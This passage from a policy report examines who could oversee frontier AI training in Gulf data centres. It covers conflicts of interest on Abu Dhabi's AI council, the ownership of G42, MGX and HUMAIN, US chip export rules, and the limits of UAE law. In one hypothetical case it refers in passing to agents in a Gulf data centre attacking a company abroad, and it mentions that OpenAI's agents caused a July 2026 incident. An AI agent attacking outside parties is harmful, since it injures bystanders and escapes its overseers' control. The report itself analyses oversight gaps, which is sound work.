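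Neither account mentions any power to inspect data centres, license training runs, demand developers' records or issue fines, or any duty to publish decisions. The articles of the law may go further than these summaries, and lawyers describe the council's role in different ways. Latham & Watkins credit it with regulating and overseeing AI projects. The law firm Akin writes of an important role in "regulating, implementing and developing policies" (Akin's *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025)), which could mean only that the council writes policy.

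The council might get its way without formal powers, since any large AI project in Abu Dhabi needs land, electricity and usually money from people its members know well. But a regulator has to act when a company breaks a rule, whereas an influential investor can ignore the violation without any outsider learning about it.

The ruler named six members when he founded the council and added three in February 2025. The table lists the posts they held then, mostly according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi reconstitutes AI policy council* (2025), with some later changes.

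| Member of AIATC | Public office | Posts in bodies that build, buy or finance AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed (chair) | National security adviser; a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi | Chairs G42, MGX and the conglomerate IHC |
| Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed (vice chair) | Crown prince of Abu Dhabi; chairs its Executive Council | None listed |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Member of the Executive Council | Heads the state fund Mubadala; vice chair of MGX; director of G42 |
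| Jassem Al Zaabi | Chairs Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance | Chairs the telecoms group e&; director of MGX and G42 |
| Faisal Al Bannai | Secretary general of ATRC | Chairs the defence group EDGE |
| Peng Xiao | None | Chief executive of G42; director of MGX |
| Ahmed Al Mazrouei | Chairs the Abu Dhabi Executive Office | None listed |
| Sultan Al Jaber | Minister of industry and advanced technology | Heads the oil company ADNOC, which part-owns an AI company with G42 |
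| Mohamed Alsuwaidi | Minister of investment | Headed the state fund ADQ; since 2026, chief executive of the finance group Judan |

Seven of the nine help to run an organisation that builds, buys or finances AI. Four of them (Sheikh Tahnoun, Al Mubarak, Al Zaabi and Peng Xiao) sit on the boards of both G42 and MGX. The state news agency named six people as present at MGX's February 2026 board meeting, including these four (WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s first board meeting of 2026* (2026)).

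The same four men can set the emirate's policy on Stargate UAE, build it as directors of G42, and own part of its main customer, OpenAI, through MGX. The law that created the nuclear regulator FANR barred its board members from taking part in the work they regulated, and a similar rule would exclude most of AIATC's members.

Defenders can reply that AIATC is a planning council and that nobody should expect it to behave like FANR. Plenty of governments ask company executives to advise them on industrial strategy. That is a fair defence of the council, but somebody else would then have to oversee the companies, and it is hard to see who that would be within the emirate. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi forms AI and Advanced Technology Council* (2024) described the council as arguably bringing technology policy closer to the ruler and his Executive Council, so a separate inspectorate would have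 to challenge people at the top of the government.

### Who owns G42 and MGX

Sheikh Tahnoun chairs G42, a private company, and is its controlling shareholder. Mubadala took a stake in 2020, when it handed G42 the data-centre operator Khazna and another technology firm. The American private-equity firm Silver Lake paid $800 million for a minority holding in 2021, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, then joined G42's board, where Silver Lake also has a seat.

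G42 and Mubadala founded MGX in 2024. It began with Abu Dhabi's money but now manages other investors' money too. In July 2026 it closed a $49 billion fund with investors from Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*.

MGX has invested in three competing developers of frontier models. It already held shares in Anthropic when it helped lead a $30 billion funding round in February 2026. It joined a $65 billion round in May and bought more shares when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX's paper profit on the holding was about $20 billion on 19 November. MGX also helped lead OpenAI's $122 billion round in March, its fifth addition to its original investment. In January it joined a $20 billion round at Elon Musk's xAI, which has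 since merged with his rocket company SpaceX.

Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first refused money from the region on national-security and moral grounds but later changed its mind.

Sheikh Tahnoun has another route into these companies besides MGX. He chairs Judan, a finance group that IHC set up in early 2026. That March, Judan agreed to buy 50.1% of Alpha Wave Global, an American investment firm with stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (The National's *IHC's Judan buys stake in OpenAI investor Alpha Wave* (2026)). Mohamed Alsuwaidi, the chief executive who announced the purchase, is also the UAE's minister of investment and a member of AIATC.

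These minority holdings give Abu Dhabi a reason to be lenient with the three developers, though no evident power to direct them. If OpenAI wanted to train a model at Stargate UAE and an Emirati agency held it up for tests, the delay would cost two companies that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs, G42 as the landlord and MGX as a shareholder.

However, a fund that owns shares in three rivals has little motive to favour one of them, and an AI disaster that turned governments against the whole industry would hurt it badly. MGX said its money would help pay for Anthropic's safety research. Such an investor has good reason to fear a public catastrophe but much less reason to report a small failure that might stay private, and small failures are most of the evidence an overseer has.

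### The Saudi crown prince's three chairs

Saudi Arabia's arrangement is simpler because one man, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, holds the posts. He has chaired the Public Investment Fund since 2015, when the government moved it from the finance ministry to an economic council that he led. He also chairs the board of SDAIA, the national AI authority, while its president, Abdullah Alghamdi, runs it day to day. In May 2025 the crown prince launched HUMAIN and became its chairman.

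The fund wholly owned HUMAIN at first. In October 2025 the fund and the state oil company Aramco announced a plan for Aramco to buy a large minority stake, which Nexithon Technologies puts at 49%. The sale would hardly change who is in charge, because the fund's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, was also Aramco's chairman at the time of the announcement.

SDAIA used to build AI models as well as write policy about them. Its National Center for AI developed ALLaM, a family of language models for Arabic and English, and IBM began offering one version to its customers in 2024. After HUMAIN's launch, ALLaM became a HUMAIN product. In August 2025 the company released HUMAIN Chat, an Arabic chatbot that ran on a version with 34 billion parameters. Neither SDAIA nor HUMAIN appears to have published the terms of the handover.

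Critics could fairly describe SDAIA's transfer of ALLaM to HUMAIN as a public authority giving its best-known asset to the crown prince's company. But the transfer also removed a conflict of interest, since SDAIA no longer has to judge a model that its own staff made. Abu Dhabi has not made that separation at ATRC, which builds the Falcon models and also has a voice in policy. SDAIA may have lost much of its ability to test models, though, because people who have trained a large model are best able to test others, and those who worked on ALLaM had good reason to follow it to HUMAIN.

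### How far up an order would have to go

Suppose HUMAIN trains a frontier model at Oxagon and an engineer at SDAIA finds that it helps users write malicious code. SDAIA's president would need his board's support to order a halt, and the crown prince chairs both that board and HUMAIN. If the telecoms commission, CST, took up the matter instead, it would go through the communications minister to the prime minister, who is also the crown prince. The cybersecurity authority, NCA, answers to the king, who is 90 and has left most daily government to his son, the crown prince.

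The UAE has a little more room to police such companies because it is a federation. The new AI and Data Authority answers to a Cabinet led by the ruler of Dubai, who does not chair G42 and, as far as anyone knows, owns none of it. In theory, a federal minister could rule against an Abu Dhabi company. But Abu Dhabi supplies much of the federal budget, and the president, who signs federal decrees, is the brother of G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun. A minister who ordered G42 to shut down a cluster would be asking the president to oppose his own brother.

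The critics' central claim is therefore that no official below the ruler can rule against these companies. That is too strong to be true. FANR made ENEC, the state company that owned the Barakah reactors, wait for its operating licence, even though ENEC's chairman, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, was already among the most powerful men in Abu Dhabi.

But Al Mubarak does not belong to the ruling family, and the president wanted a regulator that foreign governments would trust, because the supply of fuel and technology depended on it. A more careful version of the claim is that an official can rule against such a company when the ruler has already decided that he wants this. The nuclear treaty only partly solved the problem of whether an absolute ruler can bind himself to keep wanting it.

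There is also evidence of this problem in countries without a monarch. In a 2016 study, the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared how public and private facilities in the United States complied with federal laws on clean air and safe drinking water. The public facilities broke the law more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them for it. Their explanation applies well to the Gulf. A fine on a public body only moves money between public accounts, so it does little to deter violations, and the body's managers can appeal to politicians over the regulator's head. The American regulators also faced pressure to act from independent courts and a free press, which Gulf regulators do not.

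### What critics say about G42's past

Critics also point to the conduct of companies close to the Abu Dhabi leadership. The best-known case is ToTok, a free messaging and calling app that spread quickly in the UAE, where the authorities blocked calls on most foreign apps. In December 2019 The New York Times reported, citing American officials, that the Emirati government was using the app to follow its users' conversations and movements. G42 was reportedly the app's only registered shareholder. Apple and Google removed ToTok from their app stores. Its founders denied that it spied on anyone, and the Emirati telecoms regulator replied that the country's laws forbid unlawful interception.

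The public never saw the intelligence behind the report, and G42's registered shareholding does not prove that it ran the app. The reaction to the allegation is better evidence about oversight than the allegation itself. Two American companies acted within days, while the national regulator, whose job was to find out whether the allegation was true, offered reassurance and is not known to have published any investigation.

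Two members of AIATC also had ties to DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity firm that Faisal Al Bannai founded and where Peng Xiao ran a subsidiary before he led G42. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence staff at DarkMatter had helped the Emirati state break into the phones of activists, journalists and foreign officials. Al Bannai had denied in a 2018 interview that the firm did any hacking. In 2021 three of the Americans agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle criminal charges over their work for an Emirati company that prosecutors did not name. None of this concerns G42 directly, but it suggests that the state has in the past treated private technology firms as an extension of its security services, and such a firm would not welcome an outside inspector.

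The accusations about China have affected G42's business most. G42 ran trials of a Covid-19 vaccine with the Chinese state company Sinopharm, worked with the genetics company BGI and used Huawei equipment. A fund linked to G42 also held about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. American officials feared that technology or genetic data would reach the Chinese government through these ties. In January 2024 a committee of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department to consider export controls on G42.

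G42 rejected the committee's accusations. It had already promised to phase out Huawei's equipment, and in February 2024 it announced that it had sold its investments in China. But when the Commerce Department gave G42 access to advanced chips without licences in July 2026, a subscription news service in Washington still described an "alleged history of technology transfers to China" (The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026)). The officials who granted that access could read the American intelligence on G42 and may have found the allegations weak, or they may have had other reasons to please the UAE.

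### What an owner or a shareholder can enforce

People who reject the critics' view can cite the China episode. Within a few months G42 changed its suppliers and sold a portfolio, and Peng Xiao said publicly that the company could not work with both the Americans and the Chinese. The company did what its owner decided, without a regulator having to prove a breach or defend its case on appeal. If Sheikh Tahnoun wanted to require every tenant of Stargate UAE to give its safety tests to a government laboratory before a model goes into use, he could have the condition written into G42's contracts faster than the EU could amend a guideline.

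Rulers can direct the companies they own, and this may turn out to be the most practical way to get safety conditions into Gulf data centres. But G42 changed course on China under outside pressure, because it wanted American chips and Microsoft's money. Owners enforce the rules that serve their interests, and the China episode doesn't show whether they would enforce caution in the harder cases for AI, where it loses G42 a customer and brings nothing in return.

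Foreign shareholders can supply some of the missing pressure. When Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024, G42 gave assurances about security and the responsible use of AI in an agreement that Microsoft had worked out with the UAE and US governments. If G42 breaks its promises, Microsoft can reportedly claim damages through arbitration in London, which would keep the dispute out of Emirati courts. This is a stronger constraint than most regulators in the region have imposed. G42 told EnterpriseAM in November 2026 that it maintains "substantial ties to the United States" through its partnerships and shareholders.

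Microsoft is an odd choice of inspector, however. It supplies G42 with cloud software, has data-centre projects with it in the UAE, and owns a large part of OpenAI. The agreement is also mainly about keeping American technology away from China. If Microsoft's own partner wanted to train a dangerous model, Microsoft would have as much reason as G42 to allow it. HUMAIN's known owners are both Saudi state companies, so it does not even have a foreign shareholder in Microsoft's position.

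### Other states that promote and regulate at once

Defenders of the Gulf arrangements also accuse the critics of a double standard. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, belongs to the ministry that tries to attract AI investors. The American office that controls chip exports is part of a department whose main job is to help American business. The Trump administration has even taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in US Steel, as EnterpriseAM notes.

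Oil provides a more rigorous test of whether separation matters. Norway divides the work among a ministry that makes policy, a regulator, and a state-controlled company that drills, and aid agencies long recommended this model to other producers. In 2011, Mark Thurber, David Hults and Patrick Heller tested that advice by comparing ten oil-producing countries. They found that separation had worked in countries with capable institutions and real political competition. Where leaders had no serious rivals, countries often seemed to manage well enough with one body doing all three jobs, although the researchers warned that such arrangements might not survive a change in politics.

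This is the best scholarly support for the Gulf approach, since both countries have leaders of that kind. But the study was about how well countries developed their oil, which every ruler wants to do. Safety is different because preventing accidents brings in no money, so a single body responsible for both profit and safety will tend to drop safety.

The United States ran into this problem with nuclear power. A 1954 law opened the field to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting and licensing their reactors. By the early 1970s many people thought the commission was too lenient with the industry, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave its licensing work to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The defenders are right that mixing the two jobs is common and that democracies do it too. But the American arrangement ended because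 scientists and journalists could criticise the commission in public, and because a legislature that did not answer to the commission could abolish it.

### Who would find out

The legislatures of both countries have little power to check companies that their rulers own. In the UAE, half of the Federal National Council's forty members are chosen in limited elections, and members can question federal ministers. But AIATC belongs to Abu Dhabi, not the federation, and G42 and MGX are companies, so the council cannot oversee most of the important AI institutions. Saudi Arabia's Shura Council discusses government agencies' annual reports and can recommend changes, but the king appoints all its members, so they are unlikely to recommend that the crown prince give up a chairmanship.

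Courts in both countries hear complaints against the state. Saudi Arabia has a separate system of administrative courts, the Board of Grievances, and a company could ask it to cancel an agency's order. But the Board may not review acts of sovereignty, and the king appoints its judges. Courts of this kind can protect a company from a regulator that is too strict, but usually nobody has the right to sue when a regulator is too lenient.

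The press is the remaining possible check. WAM belongs to the Emirati state, and The National belongs to a media group that another of the president's brothers controls. Both report accurately on who attended a meeting or how much a fund raised, and much of what outsiders know about MGX comes from them, but neither is likely to investigate it. An Emirati law of 2021 punishes spreading rumours and false news online, and Ahmed Mansoor, the country's best-known human-rights activist, has been in prison since 2017. In Saudi Arabia, police arrested the economist Essam al-Zamil in September 2017 after he publicly doubted the government's valuation of Aramco. Prosecutors charged him with terrorism offences, not over those remarks, and a court later sentenced him to fifteen years in prison. His case is likely to deter critical writing about HUMAIN.

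News does get out through foreigners. Reuters learned of the plan to break up the Abu Dhabi campus from six anonymous sources. Anthropic's listing puts it under American disclosure rules, and MGX must report to its fund's outside investors, but these reports cover finances. In case B, where agents in a Gulf data centre attack a company abroad, the victim can go public whatever the host government prefers. In case A there is no victim yet, and if a developer skipped its safety tests before a training run in Abu Dhabi, the people most likely to know would be its engineers. Most engineers in the UAE are foreigners whose right to live there usually depends on their job.

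## The view that the United States is the real overseer

American companies design the advanced chips in Gulf data centres, and American law can require a licence before anyone ships them, even from a factory in Taiwan. The United States can therefore withhold chips without relying on an engineer in Abu Dhabi to speak up. Some people conclude that this power lets it govern the data centres, whatever local law allows. If they are right, it matters less whether an Emirati or Saudi official can refuse a prince, because the prince's companies need American permission to grow.

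This hold lasts because new generations of chips arrive every year or two, and G42 and HUMAIN still have far more chips to buy than they own. A company that lost its access could keep running its old chips but would struggle to win customers who wanted the newest ones.

G42's break with its Chinese suppliers is the best evidence for this view, and the company may go further. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 had discussed selling a majority stake to American companies. CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*, a weaker source that relays the report, gives long-term access to chips as the reason. No Emirati regulator has publicly won a comparable concession from G42.

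### What the July 2026 rule changed

BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, sorts countries into groups that determine how easily American exporters can sell them sensitive goods. Until July 2026 the UAE was in groups D:3 and D:4, which cover countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a rule that took effect on 10 July and that BIS published in the Federal Register four days later, moved the UAE to group A:5, alongside Washington's closest partners.

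For AI chips the move changed less than the headlines suggested. An exporter still needs a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE unless the recipient and every end user are on a new list of approved entities. The list has three parts:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors.
- G42 and its cloud company Core42.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

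The government agencies and the American companies can also use a broad exemption for some military, satellite and industrial goods, while G42 and Core42 can receive only the chips and related equipment. MGX is not on the list and still needs licences, though BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" applications involving the company. Anyone else in the UAE can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

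The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the change partly by the UAE's "commitment to implementing effective export controls to protect sensitive technology". It called the country a regional leader in export controls and noted that a BIS export control officer works there. The BIS press release *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the UAE reaffirmed a promise to match its domestic AI investment with investment in American data centres. Neither document names a new security measure that the UAE agreed to take.

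In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the UAE is the only member of group A:5 that belongs to none of the international export-control groups. She also cited reports that political appointees had overruled career staff who feared that the technology would reach China.

### The April 2027 deadline

G42 and Core42 have only temporary places on the list. In the explanatory part of the rule, BIS wrote that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 6, 2027", they will have to apply again to stay approved. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, give the date as 10 April. The published rule gives 6 April, 270 days after it took effect, both times it mentions the deadline. The 10 April date may come from counting 270 days from the rule's publication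 on 14 July.

A note to the list ends the two companies' authorisation automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Unlike the explanation, this binding text does not mention the companies becoming American. Read literally, it means G42 would lose its authorisation on that date even if it had new American owners, unless BIS acted first.

Lawyers disagree about what the clause requires. Covington (2026) reads it as a lapse that the companies can avoid by becoming American. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) interprets it as requiring them to have their headquarters in the United States or re-apply. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that BIS never defined the phrase. Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language and did not know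 whether to take it seriously. G42 might satisfy it by incorporating in an American state, selling a majority stake, or putting its most sensitive operations under a separate board.

According to EnterpriseAM, Washington may want a way out if technology leaks to China, something to trade in later negotiations, or a stake in a valuable company. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become majority-owned by American investors, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. G42 has not confirmed this and declined to discuss "specific regulatory or corporate considerations" with EnterpriseAM.

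American investigators with a warrant can demand data that American companies hold abroad, so a sale that gave Americans control of G42 would put its data within their reach. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would wreck G42's offer of "sovereign AI", computing that foreign governments can buy without coming under American law. The sale might also help Emirati regulators, because an official who fined G42 would no longer be defying the president's brother, at least not to the same degree.

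### The promises that came before

The July rule replaced a system in which G42 had to qualify for each shipment. The earliest part of that system was the 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42, which the companies call an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Its full text is not public, but Microsoft described it as binding and said it covered trade rules, security and responsible AI. Because Microsoft holds the contractual claim, the US government depends on a private company to enforce the agreement.

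In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, called Stargate UAE the partnership's "first mover" and described investment in both countries (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, 2025). The bargain was mainly commercial, although it also provided for a joint working group on AI, according to The National (2026).

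American chips reached the UAE slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). G42 had earlier sought 100,000 a year. Commerce reportedly gave its approval only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges. Advanced American chips arrived in May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy in Washington (2026). Only a first batch had reached G42 when the July rule came out.

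To meet such conditions, G42 built what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of controls around its American chips. Morgan Lewis writes that some Emirati companies have designed compliance systems covering physical security, cybersecurity and diversion, and it expects American officials to judge other companies in the region by these systems. In February 2026 G42 announced plans to go further. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that G42 would use cryptographic tracking and check the identity of its end users. G42 would also build a "common operating picture", a shared view of activity in its clusters. Helberg said this could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether outsiders were using the clusters improperly.

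The working group met on 26 March. In its 6 April account of the meeting, the State Department said that the Regulated Technology Environment was already operating but that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture. It promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The July rule then gave G42 the chips without making any of this a condition.

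Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, told Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, that the change would strengthen security rather than weaken it. G42 may well keep its controls, since it wants BIS to renew its status in April. But BIS can no longer accuse G42 of breaking the terms of a licence.

### Saudi Arabia still needs licences

Saudi Arabia signed its own AI partnership with the United States in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington. The White House described it as giving Saudi Arabia access to American systems in return for protecting American technology. HUMAIN, which had spoken of 600,000 chips over three years, was allowed up to 35,000, the same number as G42 and on similar conditions. According to Just Security, it received at least some of these that December.

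No other Middle Eastern state had the UAE's new status in July 2026, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). HUMAIN's October plan with Nvidia for around 27,000 chips therefore still depends on American export approval, The National reported. In November the Commerce Department approved 300,000 chips for Qatar, up to 200,000 of them for American-owned data centres there, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). Saudi officials have good reason to ask for a similar deal, and Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template for the Gulf.

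HUMAIN would find it much harder than G42 to become American. The sale of a stake to Aramco closed on 1 November 2026 and left the Public Investment Fund with 51%, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). For now, Washington has more routine control over new chips for HUMAIN than over those for G42, because officials can set terms on each Saudi order.

### What the American conditions guard against

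Control over chips amounts to oversight of frontier AI only if American officials use it to ask about the safety of AI models, including what a model can do, who tests it and who can stop a training run. So far they have mostly asked about diversion, meaning chips or computing time reaching someone Washington wants to exclude, above all in China. They have also asked for security, such as guarded buildings and defences against hackers.

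| Arrangement | Diversion | Security | Model safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, 2024 | Trade rules | General promises | General promise of responsible AI |
| US–UAE partnership, May 2025 | Talks on export controls | "Demonstrable security compliance" for chips | None published |
| Licences for G42 and HUMAIN, November 2025 | Reporting to Washington | "Rigorous" requirements | None published |
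| US–Saudi partnership, November 2025 | Protection of American technology | General promises | None published |
| G42's Regulated Technology Environment | Controls on American chips | Controls on access to them | None published |
| G42's February 2026 proposal | Tracking of chips, checks on users | Shared view of its clusters | None published |
| BIS rule, July 2026 | List of approved recipients | No new condition | None |

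Only the 2024 agreement touches on the safety of models, and its public wording is too general for anyone to test. Most of these documents are secret, however, and one of them might contain a safety clause. In August 2026 two senior House Democrats asked the commerce secretary for the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls, in a letter that the Office of Representative Kamlager-Dove (2026) released. But in public, both the officials who praise these arrangements and their opponents talk about China. The thirteen numbered questions in Warren's letter and the House letter cover national security, China and the Trump family's business interests, and none is about what anyone will train in Abu Dhabi.

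Security conditions help with safety in one respect. A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so a well-guarded cluster protects people far from the Gulf. Just Security warns that such theft may become harder to prevent now that the US government has less visibility and legal authority in the region.

Some older American rules still apply to approved entities. According to Covington, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will train a model for a Chinese party's weapons programme or military intelligence. This is the closest thing to a rule about models, but it depends on who will use the model and for what, so it would not cover an American developer that accidentally trained a dangerous one.

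The July rule removed the licences that had limited Chinese companies' remote use of chips in the UAE. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restored some of that control with new rules that restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres generally, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI has already cancelled a $150 million lease. The US government can evidently act quickly against uses of foreign data centres that worry it.

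The test cases show that this machinery has little to do with safety. In case A, if OpenAI starts a frontier training run at Stargate UAE, no one needs a licence for the chips because OpenAI, Oracle and G42 are all approved entities, and the July rule does not require anyone to tell BIS about the run. If the developer rents computing power at Oxagon instead, officials could ask who the customers will be before the chips leave for Saudi Arabia, but their questions would be about hardware and would come perhaps a year before anyone designed the model.

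In case B, checks on end users and a common operating picture could help investigators find the tenant whose agents had attacked, which would be better than having no records. But if the tenant were OpenAI, whose agents caused the July 2026 incident, it would have passed every check, because the controls are designed to catch unauthorized users and OpenAI is allowed to use the chips.

The US government might be able to control a developer more directly than through the chips in the data centres it rents. Most companies likely to train a frontier model in the Gulf are American. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would also have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports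 that in June 2026 the White House placed sweeping export controls on Anthropic after a day of tense calls with its chief executive. The US government can therefore act against a developer within a day, but it does so case by case, and it would have fewer ways to control a model that G42 or HUMAIN built for itself.

### Whether Washington would use its power for safety

BIS would be poorly suited to inspecting AI safety. It has posted only about a dozen export control officers abroad in recent years, and several of them cover more than one country. They usually visit buyers to confirm that goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. Counting servers in Abu Dhabi would not show an officer whether a model helps its users make weapons. The Commerce Department has specialists who test models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but none of the published Gulf arrangements gives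 them a role.

Fewer licences will ease the workload of BIS, which estimated that the July rule would save exporters about 50 applications a year, worth $950 in paperwork. But one licence can cover tens of thousands of chips, and officials wrote their conditions into the licences.

American officials also want to sell chips. Commerce approved nearly 879,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported by Korea JoongAng Daily. It is unclear how many of these Nvidia and AMD shipped. Still, the approvals make it hard to believe that the department would hold up a friendly government's order because a developer had skipped a safety test. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and EnterpriseAM notes that the country's stakes in American AI developers give Washington a strong reason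 to keep supplying chips.

Trump also has a possible conflict of interest. Four days before his second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoun and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that he had not discussed the UAE's chips with the family or the company, and the White House denies any conflict. No one has shown that the administration issued the rule in return for the investment. But Gulf regulators found independence the hardest requirement to meet, and an American president whose family does business with G42's chairman does not obviously meet it either.

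The war with Iran has made Washington less inclined to press the Gulf states. The UAE lobbied against the war but joined it after Iranian attacks, carrying out dozens of airstrikes and helping keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. Its officials went to the White House during the war to ask for better export status, and BIS cited the UAE's military help when it granted the request. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told The Wall Street Journal that being a good partner against Iran did not prove the UAE could keep a data centre secure. The United States also needs its Gulf bases more than it did before the war, so threatening to cut off chips would now be riskier.

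The war may leave less in the Gulf to oversee. Just Security calculated that a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States, assuming a six-month delay, 10% higher building costs (excluding the computers), and annual insurance at 0.5% of capital spending. American developers with a choice might then train their models at home, where US authorities can reach them more easily.

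The Commerce Department must decide by 6 April 2027 whether G42 keeps its access. It could then ask for notice of large training runs, or for its own testers to see a model before G42's tenants use it. BIS issued the July rule without public consultation or a vote in Congress, and it could add such conditions the same way.

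## Legal powers over AI in the UAE outside the financial free zones

The US has not made model safety a condition of its chip sales, so any duty to report a training run in Abu Dhabi, or to let testers examine the model, would have to come from Emirati law. The financial free zones have their own civil rules, but ADGM covers only two islands in the city of Abu Dhabi, and the DIFC is only a district of Dubai. The UAE-US AI Campus is in neither, so federal law applies there alongside Abu Dhabi's own laws. Federal law lets officials demand a good deal from hospitals, banks and telephone companies, but gives them almost no power to compel anyone training a model.

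### Nine years of strategy and guidance

Omar Sultan Al Olama became AI minister in October 2017, the same month the government launched its national AI strategy, which runs to 2031. An AI Office under the minister led the work. In February 2018 the government added a Council for Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain to promote adoption and advise on ethics. Bulleri, Mounir and colleagues (2026) write in *Corporate Governance 2026* that the strategy also envisaged governance frameworks and "regulatory review mechanisms" to keep AI systems safe.

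Most of the later measures were guidance. The AI Office issued an ethics guide in December 2022, and the charter followed in June 2024; neither is binding. According to Latham & Watkins, a government policy on the UAE's international stance on AI lists adherence to such standards as an enforcement priority. It is unclear what officials could enforce, since the standards are not binding.

A 2018 federal decree-law on "projects of future nature", designed for new technology, lets the Cabinet grant interim licences and temporary exemptions from federal law to projects that existing rules do not cover. Dubai's AI Sandbox is similar and may help companies seek exemptions if the relevant authorities agree, according to WAM's *Dubai Future Foundation launches AI Sandbox* (2026). The Cabinet could in principle attach safety tests to an interim licence. But a developer needs a licence or an exemption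 only when a rule would otherwise block its project, and no federal rule restricts model training.

### The AI and Data Authority

Three bodies merged into the AI and Data Authority in June 2026. The AI Office had written strategy, the digital-government arm of the telecoms regulator (TDRA) had overseen online public services, and the UAE Data Office was supposed to enforce the data protection law. Al Olama, the authority's chairman, now answers to the Cabinet for all three functions.

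According to the official announcement, which Zawya carried in full, the authority will propose laws and policies, lead the national AI strategy and manage government data. It will also set standards for managing data and AI, ensure "compliance across federal entities" and work to increase the digital economy's share of GDP. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority* calls this a dual mandate, to speed up AI adoption and to govern AI. Adoption has the clearer target, since the Cabinet said in April that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations should run on AI agents within two years.

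Lawyers disagree about whether private companies should expect the authority to regulate them. Morgan Lewis reports that the market generally expects the authority to finish the regulations under the data protection law and start enforcing it. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, describes the stated mandate as "primarily federal-government-facing" and warns against assuming any power over the private sector. It says the authority is likely to affect companies mainly through procurement, since suppliers of AI systems to the government may have to accept new standards and audits. The law firm Al Tamimi says in *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data* that much depends on whether the authority receives powers to make rules, supervise or enforce.

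The disagreement is partly about timing, because Morgan Lewis are predicting and the Mondaq commentary describes the announcement as it stands. The commentary is the safer guide for now, because a decree-law gave the Data Office its powers over companies and moving them to another body would normally take a second decree-law. The government does not appear to have published one in the five months after the announcement. Publication can be quicker, as with the UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law Establishing and Regulating the National Media Authority* (2025), which appeared in the official gazette on the day the president issued it and took effect three months later. It lists the authority's powers in detail, including accrediting foreign correspondents who work in free zones.

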